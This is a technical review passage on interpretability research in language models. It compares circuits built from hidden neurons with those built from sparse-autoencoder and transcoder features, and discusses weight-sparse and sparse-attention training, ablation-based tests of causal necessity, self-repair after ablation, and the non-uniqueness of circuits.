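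Surprisingly, rescaling a single neuron in layer 23 could change the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas", in most of the 50 questions. This suggests that the neuron contributes to the step from a state to its capital across the whole set of questions, not only in the Dallas example. Its automatic description mentions the word "is" in sentences about state capitals.

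The neurons fit their group names only loosely. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and the other to various places in Texas. One "say Austin" neuron promotes words that end in "un". The researchers chose the rescaling factor separately for each group, from a range of −4 to 4, and left 234 of the 257 neurons out of the explanation. The experiment shows that a neuron circuit can contain the same intermediate steps as a transcoder graph, but not that the rest of the circuit is readable.

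The neurons in the agreement circuits are similarly mixed in how easy they are to interpret. In a 500-neuron circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", one neuron in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages, which makes its role easy to guess. A neuron in layer 30 responds positively to the English "it" and negatively to various Russian nouns and pronouns. Another, among the four with the highest scores on the subject noun, has an automatically generated description about production processes in the chemical industry. The description may be poor, but a reader who relied on it would not connect the neuron with grammatical number. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

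Direct comparisons of interpretability also depend on the kind of neuron. Crowdworkers for Marks and colleagues rated SAE features significantly more interpretable than neurons, and features from the circuits more interpretable than random features. But the "neurons" they rated were the coordinates Marks and colleagues had used, not hidden neurons.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) tested hidden neurons in Gemma 3 4B. They treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate units, then measured how well a judge could tell the text examples that activate one unit from those that activate another. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the examples came from each unit's strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range of activations. A label based on a neuron's top examples can therefore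 be accurate for those examples but misleading for a prompt on which the neuron is only moderately active.

### Many transcoder features are neurons

Neurons and features may give circuits of similar size partly because they are often the same units. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the features of 13 public transcoders with the hidden neurons of the corresponding models. They called a feature a *neuron feature* if the directions it reads and writes both had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of a single neuron.

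In the later layers, neuron features made up about half of all active features. In the Gemma 3 family, their share of late-layer activations rose from 58% in the smallest model to 83% in the largest, even though they were a minority of the features in every dictionary. They made up at least 40% of the late-layer nodes in the attribution graphs for all but one of the transcoders. Many late-layer nodes in a graph built from transcoder features are therefore effectively individual neurons.

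In the early layers of Gemma 3 4B, however, the share of neuron features was close to zero, and it passed 50% only around the middle of the model. Neurons are also poor at detecting very specific features. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the unit that best detected the phrase, then checked whether the text that activated that unit most strongly contained the phrase. It did for 75.6% of the phrases when the units were transcoder features and for almost none when they were neurons. A circuit that depends on a particular name or expression could therefore need one feature but many neurons.

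Many of the other features are interpretable, and some detect phrases that no neuron detects. But they corresponded less closely to the MLP's own computation than neuron features did. They also differed more between training runs, so a circuit built from them is more likely to depend on which dictionary the researcher trained.

The results on fidelity are similarly divided. Keeping only the most active neurons in a layer approximates the full MLP's output poorly, with a larger squared error than a constant average. Shabalin and Piotrowski improved the approximation by training one linear map to correct the pruned output. The model's predictions then stayed closer to the original's than with transcoders, although the transcoders still reconstructed the MLP output more accurately. Some of what a transcoder reconstructs may therefore have little influence on the model's predictions. The comparison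 somewhat favours the neurons, because the researchers trained the map partly to match the original model's predictions, while transcoders are usually trained to match only the MLP's output.

In attribution graphs, transcoders from Google's Gemma Scope collection had higher replacement scores than pruned neurons at 10 to 100 active units per token, but TopK transcoders did not.

### Circuits that change from prompt to prompt

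A circuit for a whole task can be small because the same few units matter on every prompt, or because averaging removes units that matter on only some prompts. To examine this, Li and Subramani found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, keeping the top 10% of nodes each time. They measured how much of a typical prompt's circuit consisted of nodes that appeared in at least half of that task's circuits. For attention heads and MLP blocks, the median was 89% with integrated gradients and 78% with RelP. For hidden neurons, it was only about 4% with either method.

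The 10% cut-off probably exaggerates how much the circuits vary between prompts. The models have at least 229,376 hidden neurons, so the top 10% is nearly 23,000 neurons per prompt, and many of those must have small scores. The same 200 high-scoring neurons could appear on every prompt and still make up less than 1% of the circuit. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a task-level list of neurons as a description of what happens on each prompt.

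The choice of attribution method also changes which neurons are in the circuit. Li and Subramani found that the neuron circuits from integrated gradients and RelP had an average Jaccard index of 0.16 for the same task. Two circuits of equal size with this index share about 28% of their neurons. Li and Subramani's preliminary experiments with SAE features did not produce more consistent circuits, so the inconsistency between neuron circuits is not yet a reason to prefer features.

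### Training the model to have small circuits

Dictionaries and neuron circuits both describe a model that was trained without regard to interpretability. Another approach is to train the model to have small circuits.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), OpenAI researchers trained models on Python code, setting all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero, so each neuron has very few input and output connections. They tested the models on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they trained a mask to search for the smallest circuit that kept the task loss at a set target.

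At the same task loss, these circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in an ordinary dense model with the same general loss. Both models' circuits consisted of neurons and channels, so this result does not compare neurons with SAE features. The units are also finer, since a single MLP neuron that reads one residual channel and writes to another counts as three nodes and two edges.

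The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one neuron detects a single or double opening quotation mark, and another has a positive effect for double marks and a negative effect for single marks. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the model predicts. The researchers could list every weight involved.

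Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It measures nesting by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model treat a nested list as a flat one. The unpruned model made this mistake. Correctly predicting behavior on new inputs is better evidence for an explanation than a good faithfulness score on the original ones.

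The main obstacle is that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. The researchers had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They chose tasks that looked simple, spent about a day on each of the three circuits they explained, and removed some unnecessary nodes by hand.

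They also tried to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one by training *bridges*, which translate activations between the two at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated this change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to predict a single quotation mark. This suggests that the two models represent the type of mark in related ways, but the experiments covered only two tasks and a four-layer dense model.

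Sparse activations can have a similar effect to sparse weights. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on children's stories with 8,192 hidden neurons per layer, of which at most 8 can be active at a time. A language model wrote a description of each of 100 neurons, then used it to predict which texts would activate the neuron. Its predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer as the dense model to match its loss.

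On 15 single prompts, the median circuit had 12 neurons, and 14 of the circuits kept at least 95% of the probability the model gave its chosen word while using no more than 50 neurons. Each circuit covers only one prediction by a very small model, so these results are weak evidence of how large a circuit for a general task would be.

This model's true sparse units are known, so it also offers a rare chance to check whether dictionaries recover them. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer, each with the right number of features and the right sparsity. On average, the best match for a neuron's output direction had a cosine similarity of 0.71 in the transcoder and 0.47 in the SAE. Even with these advantages, many recovered directions were only approximate, so a feature circuit can be compact without consisting of the model's own units.

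Making an existing model's attention sparse takes much less compute. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2026, first released in December 2025) adds an on-off gate to every connection between two token positions in every head. Further training then closes as many gates as possible while holding the model's loss near a target. The sparse GPT-2 used 0.22% of its attention connections and the sparse OLMo-7B used 0.44%. Loss rose from 3.48 to 3.50 in GPT-2 and from 2.24 to 2.29 in OLMo, so the typical probability of the correct next token fell by about 2% and 5% respectively.

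Draye and colleagues then counted how many heads or attention edges a circuit needs to account for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. Across tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges. On a task that requires copying a sequence of letters, the sparse model's circuit had 9 heads, compared with 61 for the original model. For each model, they reported results from the ablation method, zero or mean, that gave smaller circuits, so the exact ratios could change if the same method were used for every model.

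Sparse attention addresses how information moves between positions, the part of the circuit that features and hidden neurons both handle badly. It leaves the MLPs unchanged, so it does not replace features or hidden neurons. Draye and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders for the MLPs in GPT-2, but found that training them for OLMo-7B would take too much compute.

### Size, readability, fidelity and cost

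For MLPs, circuit size alone is no longer a good reason to prefer features over neurons. The original comparison used neurons after the MLP's output projection instead of the hidden neurons before it, and hidden neurons do about as well as features on the one task where researchers have compared them carefully. There is a stronger case for features when a circuit depends on rare phrases, on moderate activations that a person must label, or on the residual stream. Hidden neurons are the obvious baseline for any new dictionary because testing them requires no extra training.

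| Approach | Circuit size | Readability | Fidelity | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE or transcoder features | Under 100 nodes for most of Pythia-70M's agreement performance, including error nodes | Better than hidden neurons across the full range of activations | Reconstruction error remains | New dictionaries for every model |
| Hidden neurons | About 200 for nearly all of the MLPs' contribution to agreement in Llama 3.1 8B | Similar to transcoder features at the strongest activations | No reconstruction error | No extra training |
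| Weight-sparse model | About 16 times fewer edges than a dense model | A few circuits explained down to single weights | Exact for the sparse model; uncertain for a dense one | 100–1,000 times the computation |
| Sparse attention | 5.4–97 times fewer attention edges | Clearer attention patterns, unchanged MLPs | Exact for the retrained model, which may differ from the original | Further training and a slightly higher loss |

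## Which components prove causally necessary

A small, faithful circuit can still contain many parts that the model could do without. How much an ablation proves about a part's necessity depends on which other parts were still working.

### What an ablation supports

The strongest claim of necessity is that removing a single component from the otherwise intact model makes the model fail the task. If the sufficiency test is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a sufficient circuit never makes it insufficient, then that component belongs to every sufficient circuit.

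A component can also be conditionally necessary, meaning that the model needs it for the task once certain other components are removed. Minimality tests usually establish only this kind of necessity, because they start from the isolated circuit, with any backup components outside it already turned off.

The weakest claim is that a component belongs to some sufficient set, as when a search keeps one of two redundant features.

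An ablation with no effect therefore rules out only the strongest claim. Removing a few features together eliminated subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, so those features are necessary as a group, but any one of them may not be necessary alone. Most published results show only that ablating the chosen components lowered a score more than ablating control components did, and the model may still be far from failing the task.

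### Features tied to a single word

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested features one at a time in otherwise intact models. They chose features that respond to a single vocabulary item, such as "Manhattan", and its variants. This makes dictionaries easier to compare, because two features for "Manhattan" clearly correspond, while two for "plural subject" might not.

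They analysed 3.9 million features from public SAEs for six models and grouped the SAEs into three families. The first contains Google's Gemma Scope and a similar set for GPT-2 small, the second is Llama Scope, and the third is a set of community-trained BatchTopK SAEs, which fix the total number of active features across a batch of tokens. For the ablations, they selected features whose directions aligned much more closely with one token's embedding than with any other.

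Wherever a selected feature was active in 4,096 passages of web text, they subtracted its contribution from the residual stream and measured the change in the logit of its word. As a control, they ablated random features from the same SAE with similar activation sizes. The word's logit fell significantly more than in the controls in 178 of 208 conditions, where each condition is one layer of one model with one set of SAEs.

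| Model and SAEs | Layers with a significant drop | Layers whose ablations disrupt a later layer | Features whose word keeps its rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | 25 of 26 | 71% |
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 68% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | 41 of 42 | 62% |
| Gemma 3 1B, Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | 24 of 26 | 91% |
| Gemma 3 1B, BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 68% |
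| Llama 3.1 8B, Llama Scope | 31 of 32 | 10 of 32 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, Llama Scope | 28 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 96% |

GPT-2 small is not among the 208 conditions because Cho and colleagues ablated features in only one of its layers.

Many of the significant effects are small. In Gemma 2 2B with Gemma Scope, the average logit drop was 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last quarter. These drops make the word about 2% and 23% less likely, respectively, relative to a word whose logit doesn't change.

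Also, measuring the word's logit usually shows only whether the feature makes the same word more likely to come next, not whether the model needs the feature to understand the sentence. This is because a feature that fires on "Manhattan" is active when the model has just read that word and is predicting the next token.

In Gemma 2 2B, ablations in late layers changed the output directly, while those in early layers mostly disrupted the layers that followed. Cho and colleagues measured this disruption with the logit lens, which applies the model's unembedding to an intermediate layer to get token predictions at that point. Early ablations caused 4 to 16 times more total disruption than late ones. Part of that gap may come from summing over more layers, since 22 layers follow layer 3 and only two follow layer 23.

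The output effect did not grow with depth in every model. In Llama 3.1 8B it shrank, with an average drop of 1.83 in layer 1, about 1 in layer 16 and 0.28 in layer 29. Much of the layer-1 effect comes from how close the features' directions are to the word's embedding. When Cho and colleagues ablated other layer-1 features with directions as close to that embedding as they could find, the logit fell by 1.32, compared with 1.91 for the single-token features in the same comparison. In layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B, the corresponding drops were 0.04 and 0.48, so this closeness explains little of the effect there.

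### Why the training recipe is a suspect

The last column of the table measures how replaceable features are, as the percentage whose word stays within twice its previous rank after the ablation, with some allowance for words already near the top. The figure was 96–98% for Llama Scope and 62–71% for Gemma Scope and BatchTopK, apart from Gemma Scope on Gemma 3 1B. Cho and colleagues conclude that Llama Scope features are locally redundant.

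The ranks come from the logit lens at the ablated layer, before any later layer has run. A word therefore keeps its rank because the rest of the activation vector is enough to hold it there, not because the model has compensated for the ablation. A word that starts far ahead of the others can also lose much of its score without losing its rank. The median drop in the final logit was 0.37 for Llama Scope on Llama 3.1 8B and only 0.002 for Gemma Scope on Gemma 2 2B.

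No model in the study has both Llama Scope and Gemma Scope SAEs, so the difference between them could come from the language models rather than the SAEs. The evidence about SAE training comes from comparisons within the Gemma models. In 627 cases, a Gemma Scope SAE and a BatchTopK SAE both had a feature for the same word in the same layer. Ablating the feature lowered the word's rank by an average of 278 places with BatchTopK and 196 with Gemma Scope.

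Competition between features does not seem to explain the earlier result. BatchTopK limits how many features can be active, so each one might have to represent more. Cho and colleagues tested this in layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B by comparing community SAEs that had the same number of features but used either TopK, which also makes features compete, or JumpReLU, as Gemma Scope does. If competition were the cause, TopK should have produced the larger fall, but across 142 matched words the average fall was 200 places for TopK and 311 for JumpReLU. Cho and colleagues therefore suspect other parts of the training recipe, such as the scale of training, the length of the feature directions, or the conversion of Llama Scope from TopK to JumpReLU after training. The training text and the number of features also remain possible causes.

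This is an argument by elimination, and the reversal depends on the measure. In a separate experiment on the same layer, without matching the words, TopK features mattered more by that experiment's measure, lowering the logit by 0.152 with 25 features active, compared with 0.039 for JumpReLU features with 26 active. The TopK effect fell to 0.036 when the SAE allowed 100 active features, so how necessary a feature appears depends partly on how many others are active.

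Agreement between the SAEs also varied by token type. Results from Gemma Scope and BatchTopK agreed on how many later layers a feature disrupted for 93% of code and mathematics tokens but only 29% of function words. For the token "al", as in "et al.", the logit drop in layer 22 was 0.38 with one SAE and 2.72 with the other. Cho and colleagues recommend repeating the ablations after any change of SAE family, even on the same model.

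### How self-repair hides necessity

Ablation can also underestimate a component's importance because later parts of the model respond to its removal. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and would be an obvious explanation for such backups.

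Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single attention heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is what its output adds to the correct token's logit without passing through later heads or MLPs. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

If ablating a head removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. A researcher who saw only the drop of 0.2 would underestimate the head's direct contribution by 60%.

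Self-repair occurred in many later-layer heads across several model families, but it was usually partial. It varied so much between tokens that no single percentage describes it well. On some tokens the repair exceeded the original effect, so ablating a helpful head improved the prediction.

Part of the repair comes from the final normalisation. Removing a head's output usually shortens the residual stream, and dividing by a smaller number increases all the remaining contributions. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the ablation, and no other component responds, then

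$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the divisor shrinks so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The logit changes by $0.2 - 0.51 = -0.31$, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the head's effect. On the tokens where each head had its largest direct effect, normalisation offset about 30% of that effect on average across many layers. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough indication because the ratio is unstable on single tokens.

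Another mechanism is called anti-erasure. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often account for much of this repair, but which neurons do so varies from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten contributing most to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens studied.

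Rushing and Nanda argue that partial repair does limited harm to circuit searches, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and still stand out when their measured effects shrink. Repair is a bigger problem for components near the threshold, and for narrow tasks where it is complete.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) asked four instruction-tuned models whether statements were true or false, using pairs that differed in one fact. In each model, one or two neurons had a large effect on the verdict. Setting these neurons to their values from the other statement in the pair reduced the models' preference for the right verdict by 53–57%. Swapping every activation would completely reverse the preference, a 200% change, so these neurons account for about 26–28% of the difference between the two statements.

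Ahmad and colleagues then varied the strength $\lambda$ of the core's signal from 1, its normal value, to −1, its value on the other statement. They found that a later component's contribution to the verdict was close to a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

If $\gamma$ is negative, the component opposes the core's signal in the intact model, and opposes it less as the signal weakens. An experimenter who only compares the model before and after an ablation could mistake this for a backup switching on. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. These components all promote or suppress words about truth, so the proportions don't describe the whole model. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the method could test followed the same rule, and all seven opposed the signal.

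Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues checked. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 30% that Rushing and Nanda reported, because removing a head usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, while swapping a neuron's value between two similar statements may not.

Their scale also measures how far zero can be from a neuron's neutral value. If a core neuron is at 6 on true statements and 4 on false ones, setting it to 0 on a true statement corresponds to $\lambda = -5$, a signal for "false" five times as strong as that from a real false statement. But if a sparse feature is at 8 on true statements and 0 on false ones, setting it to 0 gives $\lambda = -1$, the same as patching in its value from the false statement.

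Some components become necessary only when others are removed. To find these backups, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proposes removing a known set of components and measuring how much the effect of ablating each remaining component grows. This could also reveal backups in a feature circuit, though a gradient taken in the intact model could miss them.

### Heads that matter only in groups

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, reached a different result with attention heads. They studied prompts that label example sentences with arbitrary words, such as "foo" for pleasant experiences and "bar" for unpleasant ones, and end with an unlabelled sentence. In three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, "reader" heads find the examples of the same class as the unlabelled sentence and copy their label. "Brake" heads counteract the reader heads' tendency to favour the most recent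 label.

Gao and Gao kept 79 of Qwen3-4B's 1,152 heads at the final position and replaced the outputs of the others there. Earlier positions ran as usual, so the test covers how the model retrieves a label from the examples, not how it processes them. They report that the 79 heads preserved about 60% of the model's preference for the right label. When the replacement values came from similar prompts, the preference fell from 0.55 to 0.27 (49% of the original) for symbol-like labels and from 1.14 to 0.67 (59%) for rare words.

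A larger set of 189 heads outperformed the intact model, raising the preference to 1.44 and 2.40. Gao and Gao take this as evidence that the circuit is complete in the layers where the mechanism operates. But the late heads it omits lower that preference on balance, so the result is better evidence that the 189 heads are sufficient than that they describe everything the model does.

No single reader or brake was necessary. On prompts with an average preference of about 1.3, removing the most important reader lowered the preference by only 0.09, and removing any single head lowered it by at most 0.14. Removing 20 readers together lowered it by 0.74, while removing 20 random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. In Llama 3.2 3B, removing any one of the 288 heads tested changed the preference by at most 0.12, but removing 24 brakes together raised it by 1.90.

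Part of the explanation is that no head writes more than 0.2 directly to the preference, so a preference of 1.3 needs direct contributions from at least seven heads. But limited output can't be the whole explanation. When Gao and Gao removed 17 of the 20 readers and amplified the remaining three fourfold, they recovered only about half of the loss for rare-word labels and less for symbols. The missing readers must have carried information that these three did not.

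Gao and Gao therefore report populations of heads instead of a minimal set, and test the direction that each population reads or writes. They do not test whether individual heads become necessary once others are removed, so a smaller circuit of such heads may still exist.

The difference from feature circuits may arise partly because the units here are heads rather than features. About twenty heads write the class of each example sentence into the residual stream, all along the same direction, and none carries more than 5% of the effect. A residual-stream feature aligned with that direction would add up their contributions, so ablating the feature could destroy the behaviour even though ablating any one head barely changes it. Gao and Gao did not train SAEs to test this.

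### When several circuits pass the tests

If different circuits pass the same tests, belonging to one of them is weak evidence that a component is necessary. Méloux and colleagues made the broader version of this argument in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). They used networks small enough to let them list every candidate explanation and found several possible answers at each stage:

- Different circuits reproduced the model's behaviour without error.
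- A single circuit had several valid interpretations.
- Different algorithms matched the network's internal states perfectly under intervention.
- A single algorithm matched several different subspaces of the activations equally well.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines a language model as having strongly non-unique circuits if two of its circuits share few edges but each loses at most a small amount of the model's accuracy.

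Stricter tests may leave fewer candidate circuits. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) argues that many circuits may be faithful, but one that is also complete should be relatively unique. This depends on how researchers measure completeness. With the usual formulas, two circuits that each omit a different backup component can both get ideal scores for faithfulness and completeness.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) suggests a test that works better when components are redundant. It resembles removing the same features from both the circuit and the full model. Suppose two nodes $A$ and $B$ both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Either node is sufficient alone, so requiring a minimal circuit doesn't settle whether to choose $\{A\}$ or $\{B\}$. Setting $A$ to 0 rules out $\{A\}$, because it changes that circuit's output but not the full model's, and setting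 $B$ to 0 rules out $\{B\}$ in the same way. Only $\{A, B\}$ responds to every such intervention as the model does, so the test selects the full mechanism rather than the smallest sufficient set.

Mahale accepts that a behaviour need not have a unique explanation, but reports that the circuits he compared were not functionally interchangeable. Their low overlap therefore doesn't show that very different circuits can explain the same model equally well, though the perfect circuits in small networks do show this. Better tests may resolve some of the disagreement between published circuits, but they would not remove redundancy inside the model.

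Méloux and colleagues also suggest that an explanation need not be unique, as long as it predicts the model's behaviour or lets people control it. This standard is reasonable for a task such as removing gender from a classifier, but it is too weak to show that a model needs a particular component, because a second circuit could produce the same behaviour after the researcher disables the first.

### What recurs and what depends on the dictionary

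The most consistent pattern is that some late components lower the answer's score. McGrath and colleagues found that late MLPs lower the score of the most likely token, and Rushing and Nanda traced a similar effect to individual neurons. Gao and Gao's brake heads lower the scores of recent labels, and the late MLPs in their models also lower the answer's score.

Early components, such as GPT-2 small's first MLP and the early features in Cho and colleagues' study, tend to be necessary because so much later computation depends on them. This makes their necessity harder to interpret, since removing a word's identity would damage almost any task that uses the word.

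Individual attention heads in later layers are often replaceable, but not in every model or at every step. In Qwen3-4B, two heads account for 40% of the effect of changing the final sentence's class, while the other two models in Gao and Gao's study spread that step over more heads. Much of a decision can also depend on very few neurons, as with the one or two behind the true-or-false verdict.

Whether a *feature* is necessary depends partly on how the dictionary divides the activations. One SAE might represent a direction with a single feature at activation 6, and another with two parallel features at 3 each. Ablating the first SAE's feature removes the whole direction, but ablating either of the second SAE's features removes only half, so each looks less necessary even though the language model is the same. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore tests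 both single matches and replacements built from several features when comparing SAEs of an image encoder.

Some of this variation may come from avoidable flaws in training. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a correction for very large activations along one direction of the residual stream. Researchers subtract that direction, train the SAE only on what remains, and add the direction back before the model continues. This raised the reproducibility of the top-ranked features from 87% to 93.5% in Gemma 2 2B and from 92% to 94.5% in Gemma 2 9B. The correction doesn't determine how finely an SAE should divide the remaining activation, so researchers still have to name the dictionary when they claim a feature is necessary.
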